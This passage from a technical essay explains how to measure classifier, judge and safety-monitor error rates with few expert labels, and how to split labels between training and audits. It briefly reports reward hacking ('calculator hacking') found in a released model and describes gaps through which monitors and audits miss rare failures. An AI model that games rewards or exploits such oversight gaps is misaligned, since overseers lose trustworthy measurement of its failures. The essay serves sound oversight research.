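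Instead, she can use a second model, the surrogate, to predict the chance eᵢ that the classifier is wrong on example i. Since ℓᵢ is 0 or 1, the expected value of ℓᵢ² is eᵢ, and the quantity to minimize becomes Σ eᵢ/qᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to √eᵢ. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any loss by making qᵢ proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss.

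Kossen and colleagues made qᵢ proportional to the expected loss, which is eᵢ itself when the loss counts errors. With accurate predictions and a large pool, that choice saves no labels compared with random sampling, because Σ eᵢ/qᵢ equals N·Σ eᵢ in both cases. They did measure label savings when estimating an image classifier's accuracy, perhaps partly because they kept every selection probability above a minimum. Like the square root, a minimum shifts labels towards examples that the surrogate predicts are unlikely to be misclassified.

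The table applies these rules to the pool of 1,000 examples, with an average of 100 labels.

| How the auditor chooses | Labels near the boundary | Labels elsewhere | Standard deviation of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 90 | 1.6 |
| As the active learner did | 80 | 20 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to eᵢ | 69 | 31 | 1.6 |
| In proportion to √eᵢ | 33 | 67 | 1.2 |
| In proportion to √eᵢ, with an overconfident surrogate | 83 | 17 | 2.2 |

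The square-root rule is the best of these, and a random audit would need about 160 labels to match it. The rule still puts two thirds of the labels away from the boundary, where errors are rare but examples are numerous.

### When the surrogate is confident and wrong

In the last row of the table, the surrogate's estimate of the chance of an error away from the boundary is 0.01%, but the true chance is 1%. About 84% of audits that use this surrogate find none of the nine errors there. Their estimates centre on 2.0% with a calculated margin of about 0.4 points, so they appear to rule out the true rate of 2.9%. Most of the remaining audits find one of the nine errors and give an estimate of about 7%. The estimates are still correct on average over all audits, but an auditor runs only one, and it will usually give too low an estimate.

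If the auditor chooses half her labels at random and half according to the same overconfident surrogate, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points. The random half keeps the variance to at most about twice that of a fully random audit, however bad the surrogate is.

Kossen and colleagues draw examples without replacement, so their weights also depend on how many examples remain. The weight of the m-th of M labels is

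vₘ = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m))·(1/((N − m + 1)·qₘ) − 1),

where qₘ is the probability with which the auditor picked that example. If every remaining example was equally likely, the weight is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average.

On simpler image datasets, random sampling needed about four times as many labels to match the precision of active testing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of image, it needed about twice as many. The surrogates in these tests were groups of separately trained networks. In a smaller experiment, active testing did worse than random sampling when the classifier was used as its own surrogate, because a classifier can't detect its own confident mistakes. The best surrogate in that experiment was a random forest, a quite different kind of model that needs much less computation.

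### Testing language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and did not update it afterwards. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. Across four text-classification datasets, the typical squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than when the examples to label were chosen at random. Random sampling would need about 50% more labels to match this.

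Active testing failed in one case, where a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a model of the same size on sentences from film reviews. It failed because some of the dataset's labels were wrong. When both models are confidently right and the label is wrong, the example has a high loss but a low selection probability, so it can dominate the estimate. The researchers inspected the 45 examples with the highest losses and found that 75% were mislabeled. The problem disappeared when they removed a larger group of 136 high-loss examples.

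They also estimated the precision of a single test by resampling its weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because it treats the losses as independent even though each choice of example depends on earlier ones.

Weighted estimates work less well when models write free-form answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted them to four benchmarks and found no improvement over random sampling. They attribute this to very large weights on questions that are easy for the surrogate but not for the tested model.

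Their alternative divides the questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's ten answers to each question differ in meaning. The auditor labels random examples within each group. Classical Neyman allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. For a group with a small error rate e, that standard deviation is about √e, so this is nearly the same as the square-root rule.

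Because the true standard deviations are unknown, Liu and colleagues make the number of labels in group h proportional to

Nₕ·(√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75),

where Nₕ is the group's size and pₕ measures how often the surrogate's answers agree. The square root cannot exceed 0.5. Apart from rounding, the labelling rate in one group can therefore be at most 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times the rate in another. This prevents enormous weights, but it also limits the savings. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. On one set of academic questions, it needed 144 labels instead of 200.

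### Adding machine labels to the estimate

In active testing, the surrogate only helps choose which examples the expert labels. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) also uses the surrogate's predictions in the estimate itself, by averaging its predicted loss over the whole pool. The estimate can be accurate with very few labels, but any systematic mistake by the surrogate carries over into it.

Prediction-powered inference uses expert labels to correct such mistakes. A cheap judge, often a language model, scores a large number N of a model's outputs as right or wrong. The judge and an expert both score a smaller random sample of n outputs. The estimate is the judge's average score on the large set plus the average difference between the two scores (expert minus judge) on the small set. The second term removes the judge's bias, whatever its cause.

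Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse how much this helps. If s is the expert's score and s̃ the judge's, the estimate has variance

Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n.

Machine labels are easy to produce in large numbers, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The second term depends on how often the judge and the expert disagree.

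Suppose 5% of the model's outputs are wrong. The judge marks 8% of outputs as wrong, made up of 3% that are wrong and 5% that are right, and it misses the other 2% that are wrong. Although the judge agrees with the expert on 93% of outputs, the auditor would get a more precise estimate by ignoring it. The variance of the difference between the judge's and the expert's scores is 0.069, while the variance of the expert's scores alone is 0.0475.

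She can do better by giving the judge's correction less than full weight. The best weight here is about 0.35, which reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of the expert's scores alone, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In this example ρ² is 0.19, so 1,000 expert labels combined with the judge's scores give the same precision as about 1,240 expert labels alone. More machine labels cannot raise that number.

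### A judge no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues prove that this adjusted estimate has the lowest possible variance in their setting, so the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time but no more often than the model is right, which means such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels.

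The theorem applies when the expert and the judge give yes/no scores and the expert scores a random sample. It covers every unbiased estimate that uses only the scores, not the content of the examples.

A favourable case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and the judge flags all of the wrong outputs plus an equal number of correct ones. The judge then also agrees with the expert 95% of the time. All the errors are in the flagged 10% of outputs, but half of those outputs are correct, and only the expert can tell which. Each expert label gives as much information as 1.9 labels used without the judge. This factor approaches 2 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

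Actual judges often did much worse. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. It stayed below two except when leading models judged a far weaker one. Even a judge that usually agrees with the expert may save no labels, because at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%, the judge's scores can be uncorrelated with the expert's.

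A judge that is better than the model can save more. The limit for prediction-powered inference rises from two to four if the judge makes at least half as many mistakes as the model, and to twenty if it makes at least a tenth as many. Dorner and colleagues prove this both for judges that give probabilities and for judges that answer yes or no. The limit of two matters most for the newest models, since they are likely to be better than any available judge.

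### Choosing the labels or knowing the judge

The factor of two depends on random sampling. In the favourable case, an auditor who knew that the judge never misses an error could ask the expert about only the flagged outputs. Each label would then replace 19 random ones instead of 1.9. But if she were wrong about the judge, she would never see the errors it missed.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine active testing with prediction-powered inference more safely. They subtract a multiple of the machine-predicted loss from each true loss, after centring the predictions so that the subtraction adds no bias. When choosing examples to label, they favour those where they expect a large remainder, but give every example some chance of being selected. With the multiple set to one half, this gave more accurate estimates than random sampling on four numerical and two image datasets. Ordinary active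 testing did worse than random sampling on both image datasets, because its surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

The method also provides confidence intervals, which reached their nominal coverage in the experiments. The proof of that coverage holds only in the limit as the number of labels grows, so it gives no guarantee to an auditor with 100 labels and the overconfident surrogate from the earlier example.

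Another option is to correct the judge's scores using its known error rates. If the judge flags a share d of wrong outputs and a share f of correct ones, then

error rate = (share flagged − f)/(d − f).

In the example with 93% agreement, d is 60% and f is about 5.3%, so a flag rate of 8% correctly gives an error rate of 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates d and f from expert-labelled examples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also includes them in the estimate, and lets them vary between kinds of output.

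If the auditor already knows both rates, she needs no new expert labels, and the factor-of-two limit does not apply. But the rates can change from one model to the next, and even small changes can distort the estimate. If the judge flags 7% of a new model's correct outputs instead of 5.3%, the formula gives an error rate of 8% when the true rate is still 5%.

### Escaping the 1/ε cost

Certifying that there are no positives takes about 1/ε labels, and the same difficulty applies to an audit without outside information. If the errors could be anywhere in a large pool, no way of choosing examples can reduce the 299 labels needed to exclude an error rate of 1%.

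Using a judge doesn't remove the need for expert labels either. If the expert and the judge agree on 299 random outputs, the auditor has only ruled out a disagreement rate above 1%, so the judge's scores alone can't establish that the model's error rate is much lower than 1%.

Each method can avoid the 1/ε cost only if the auditor has reason to believe something that the labels have not shown.

| Method | What the auditor must know from elsewhere |
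|---|---|
| Random audit | Cannot avoid the cost |
| Active testing or stratified sampling | Errors are almost absent where the surrogate predicts none |
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's mistakes become rare compared with the model's as ε shrinks |
| Averaging a surrogate's predicted losses | The predictions are correct on average |
| Correcting a judge's scores with known error rates | The rates are the same for this model |

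Suppose a surrogate marks 1% of the pool as doubtful. The classifier is wrong on half of the marked examples and on none of the others, so its error rate is 0.5%. An auditor who trusts the surrogate can measure this to within 0.1 percentage points using 96 labels, all from the marked examples. A random audit would need about 19,100. If she does not trust the surrogate, she needs another 2,995 random labels from the unmarked examples to exclude an error rate above 0.1% there. The total is still about a sixth of the labels a random audit would need, but the number needed to check the surrogate grows like 1/ε.

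## How should overseers divide expert labels between training and checking?

AI developers often use one model to oversee another. A monitor reads a system's outputs and flags the harmful ones. A reward model predicts how highly experts would rate each output, and the developer trains the system to score well. Both kinds of overseer learn from expert labels, so every label used to check an overseer is one fewer for training it. Without outside knowledge, showing that an overseer's error rate is below ε takes about 3/ε labels, which can easily be more than the developer has in total.

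### When a search finds no failures

If an expert reads 1,000 random outputs and finds nothing harmful, the overseer is in the same position as the interval learner that has seen only negatives. The system may never fail, or it may fail too rarely to show up in 1,000 outputs. The labels rule out a failure rate above 0.3% at 95% confidence, but at a million outputs a day, a rate just below that would mean nearly 3,000 failures a day.

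A useless monitor can also have a low error rate. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.1%. It has a 74% chance of making no errors on 299 random outputs and so passing an audit for 1% error. The overseer also needs to know what share of harmful outputs the monitor catches. If it caught all of 29 randomly chosen harmful outputs, she could conclude that it misses fewer than 10%, but finding 29 harmful outputs by random labelling would take about 29,000 labels.

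### A budget of 1,000 labels

With 1,000 labels, an overseer who wants to show that a monitor's error rate is below 1% can reserve 299 for an audit and train on the other 701. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 labels with no errors by the monitor, so a random audit cannot do it even with the whole budget.

Allowing a few errors makes a good monitor more likely to pass, but the larger audit leaves fewer labels for training.

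| Audit labels (errors allowed) | Labels left for training | Chance of passing if true error is 0.1% | If 0.2% | If 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 (0) | 701 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 473 (1) | 527 | 92% | 76% | 32% |
| 628 (2) | 372 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 773 (3) | 227 | 99% | 93% | 46% |

A monitor with a true error rate of 0.5% would probably fail all of these audits, although it meets the 1% limit.

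An audit uses labels that could otherwise go to training. Suppose, for example, that 0.2% of outputs are harmful, all in the same recognizable way. As with a thin interval, the learner has to find one by labelling outputs at random, and then needs about 30 more labels to recognize the rest. Until then, its monitor flags nothing.

The overseer could also train two candidate monitors on the same labels and use further labels only to find out which is better. If the monitors differ on 2% of outputs and the better one is right on 70% of those, labeling 17 of the outputs where they differ will identify the better monitor 96% of the time.

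| Policy | Training labels | Chance that training finds the failures | What the checking labels can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels to training | 1,000 | 86% | Nothing, since there are none |
| Reserved random audit | 701 | 74% | Error rate below 1% |
| Comparison only | 983 | 85% | Which of two monitors is better |

The audit reduces the chance that training finds the failures, but it doesn't make the overseer more likely to miss them altogether. Under either of the first two policies, she labels 970 random outputs, including the audit, and there is a 14% chance that none of them is a failure. In 12% of cases, the audit finds a failure that training missed. She can then retrain the monitor with that example, but she needs fresh labels to bound the new version's error rate.

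If all the labels go to training and the search finds no failures, the 970 random labels can also serve as an audit, showing that a monitor that flags nothing has an error rate below about 0.31%. This works only because the learner did not choose which outputs to label.

### Choosing a model and releasing one

Some decisions need only a ranking, such as which monitor to keep or which labelling strategy to use. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues study how to rank AI agents with as few test results as possible (*Active Evaluation of General Agents*, 2026). In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives their scores, and updates its ranking. The measure of error depends only on whether the ranking identifies the best agents and puts them in the right order. On data from Atari games, a method based on voting theory reduced this error faster than Elo, the rating system used in chess.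 Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best agent was good enough to use. The same is true of the two monitors above, because the 17 labels can't be used to detect mistakes that both make.

An overseer who needs to rank monitors and bound the error rate of the one she picks should do the ranking first. If she audits five monitors on the same 299 outputs and keeps any that passes, the chance of accepting one with a 1% error rate can exceed 20%. Correcting for this takes 459 labels. If she instead picks one monitor and then audits it on fresh labels, she needs 299 plus the few used to compare the five.

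A release decision needs a bound. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company uses safety cases and reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, defines safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

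Expert labels alone could not support a demanding safety case. To show that fewer than one task in 100,000 ends in serious harm, a random audit would need about 300,000 labels without a failure.

Combining two bounds can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 1,000 random outputs contain no failures, and a monitor catches all of 29 known failures. Then at most 0.3% of outputs are failures and the monitor misses at most 10% of them, so at most 0.03% of outputs are failures that it misses. A direct audit would need about 10,000 labels to show this. But this holds only if the 29 failures are typical of those that will occur in use. Since the overseer has found none in this system, she would have to take them from staged attacks or earlier models.

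Predicting whether a problem will get better or worse is also easier than predicting how often it will occur. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model write the next response in real ChatGPT conversations and another model grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across several releases and about 1.3 million conversations, they correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

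Their forecasts of the rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high training score in ways the developer did not intend. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the graders found 35.2. Even at the higher rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would have only a 30% chance of including a case.

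### Whether unconfirmed savings count

One view is that a saving in labels is worth having even if nobody can confirm it. A monitor that catches more failures prevents more harm, even if its overseer can't prove that it does. If the monitor will run whatever the audit finds, because the alternative is no monitor, the audit only takes labels away from training.

The opposing view is that overseers can rely only on what they can prove. An overseer who cannot tell a good monitor from a bad one has to make the same decision about both. The theorems don't help her, because they guarantee label savings only beyond an unknown number of labels. The person who argues that the project has reached that number may also want to release the system.

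How overseers should divide the labels depends on the decision they face. An overseer should use labels for an audit only if its result could change what she does. If she is choosing between monitors and one of them will run anyway, she can use some labels to compare them and the rest for training. If a failed audit would stop a release, she should reserve the audit labels before training starts. She can still train the monitor with active learning, but the safety case should use the audit's bound rather than the accuracy expected from active learning.

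### Savings measured in practice

The first view also assumes that active learning saves labels, and the measurements are mixed. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the image classifier ResNet18 on three datasets. They added 500 labels per round, up to totals of 10,000 to 30,000, and ran every experiment 20 times. Without other improvements to training, active learning raised average test accuracy by only 1–4% over random labelling.

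Techniques that need no further expert labels raised accuracy by up to 60%. These included training on altered copies of the labelled images and starting from a network already trained on other images. Some active learning methods added a further statistically significant gain, but retraining after every round took roughly 20 to 60 times as much computation as training once.

These gains are in accuracy, so they do not directly show how many labels active learning saved. Where accuracy is improving slowly, even a 1% gain might take many more labels without active learning.

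Small gains are also hard to detect. Suppose exactly one of two classifiers is right on 20% of test examples. The table gives the number of random test labels needed for a 95% chance that the better classifier scores higher.

| True difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Test labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,400 |
| 2 | about 1,350 |
| 4 | about 340 |
| 6 | about 150 |

Werner and colleagues had 6,000 labelled test images for one of their datasets, and the standard test sets for the other two contain 10,000 each. An overseer with 1,000 labels could not reliably detect a one-point gain this way. If her labels are yes or no, she can label only the cases where the two monitors disagree, which takes about a fifth as many labels. But she would also have to train one monitor with each labelling strategy, and most of her labels would go into the two training sets, so she has to choose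 a strategy based on other people's experiments.

Those experiments often disagree. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) review earlier comparisons in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* and report that random labelling beat most active strategies in 89% of one group's experiments. When another group repeated a large benchmark, more than half of the strategies had no significant advantage over random labelling. Gonsior and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in experimental settings, and ran their own comparison over 4.6 million combinations of settings.

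Larger gains are possible for reward models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models, selected two responses for a judge to compare, and trained a reward model on the results. They tested the reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and treated differences below two percentage points as insignificant.

| How the method chose the two responses | Benchmark score | Difference from random (points) |
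|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | – |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 62.9% | +6.1 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better (InfoMax) | 58.7% | +1.9 |
| Two responses likely to be among the best (DTS) | 51.4% | −5.4 |

By the estimate in the previous table, about 150 test labels could be enough to detect the best method's six-point gain, but detecting a two-point difference would take well over 1,000. The reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen comparisons to match training on the complete dataset of about 60,000, or about a third fewer. The reduction was larger when Melikidze and colleagues trained language models directly on the comparisons. There, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by their best methods gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

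Comparisons with the most uncertain outcome were not the most effective. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear difference in quality gives a less noisy training signal, while comparing two strong responses teaches the model little. CAL and binary search instead select queries with uncertain answers, because they assume error-free labels, and a label that can already be inferred adds no information.

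The judge in these experiments was a language model, and human preferences can be harder to learn from. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods on simulated control tasks. The paper's active method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks when the preferences were simulated, but when they came from crowd workers, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection.

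*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also moves beyond worst-case theory for this setting. It gives what it describes as the first bound on the number of comparisons that depends on the particular problem's difficulty. An overseer would not know that difficulty in advance.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Several recent methods estimate failure rates far too low to detect with 1,000 expert labels. They either replace the expert with an automatic test for failure or assume that rare failures follow a pattern visible in more common ones.

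Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use each query's probability of producing a harmful response, which can be above zero even if every response so far has been harmless. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same factor.

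Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would produce the harmful response about 1.7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten most dangerous queries in a test. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. An overseer can use such a forecast as a warning but not as a bound, because the trend might not continue and future queries might come from a different source.

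Another approach concentrates sampling on responses that seem likely to fail. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that an event with probability 1 in 100,000 may take a million ordinary samples to estimate. Their method pauses many responses partway through and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the event. It copies responses in rare groups that seem likely to end in the event and drops some from common groups. Each response carries a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

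The estimate is unbiased only for the rate at which an automatic scorer flags responses. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the scorer catches every failure but also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses. The estimate would then be about 11 times the true rate. As with any machine judge, correcting the scorer's mistakes takes expert labels, including some for responses it did not flag.

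Some methods wrongly estimate that an event never happens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated the chance that small language models would produce a particular word, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that searched for inputs leading to the word often found none and returned zero, which an overseer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

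To compare estimators, Parulekar and Liu use a loss that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)·(t + s)^(−α) dt,

where s is a tiny number that keeps the loss finite when p is zero. With α = 2 and s close to zero, an estimate ten times too low costs nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. Under penalties like this, a method that tended to overestimate performed best. When the penalties were roughly equal, their own less biased method often won. An overseer therefore has to decide how bad it would be to miss a failure before she can choose an estimator.

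### Where the theory stops applying

Random audits and comparisons work for neural networks because they make no assumptions about how a classifier was trained. Most theorems about label savings are harder to apply. The VC dimension of a large network is far greater than 1,000, so the usual bounds guarantee nothing at this budget. Training also finds only one of the many networks that fit the labels, and an overseer cannot check where all the others would disagree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that active learning methods for reward models often rely on approximations, and that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

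Disagreement between experts can make a simple audit almost impossible to pass. Suppose a monitor is perfect, but each expert independently mislabels 10% of outputs. If one expert audited 299 outputs, the monitor would appear to make about 30 errors. Taking a majority vote of seven experts on each output, as in the noisy binary search, would cut this to about one error but require 2,093 judgements. Even then, the monitor would have only a 44% chance of showing no errors.

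The review suggests that a learner should choose both which expert to ask and which outputs to compare, because some experts' answers are more informative than others. Choosing experts this way can help with careless mistakes, but if experts disagree because they have different values, the overseer first has to decide whose judgement the monitor should follow.

An audit also applies only to the kind of outputs it sampled, and using a reward model changes the kind of outputs a developer gets. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives its highest scores to 0.5% of outputs. If a developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that output will be one of these mistakes 39% of the time, even though an audit of random outputs could correctly find an error rate of 0.5%.

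Users can change too. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest forecasting errors came from differences between their simulation and the real product. Without those differences, changes in the conversations themselves would still have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. If a similar change followed an audit, a 1% error rate could become 2.5%.

New uses can produce failures that no earlier sample contained. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. More expert labels on the old evaluations would have tightened the bound on the failures those evaluations covered, but would not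 have revealed the new ones.
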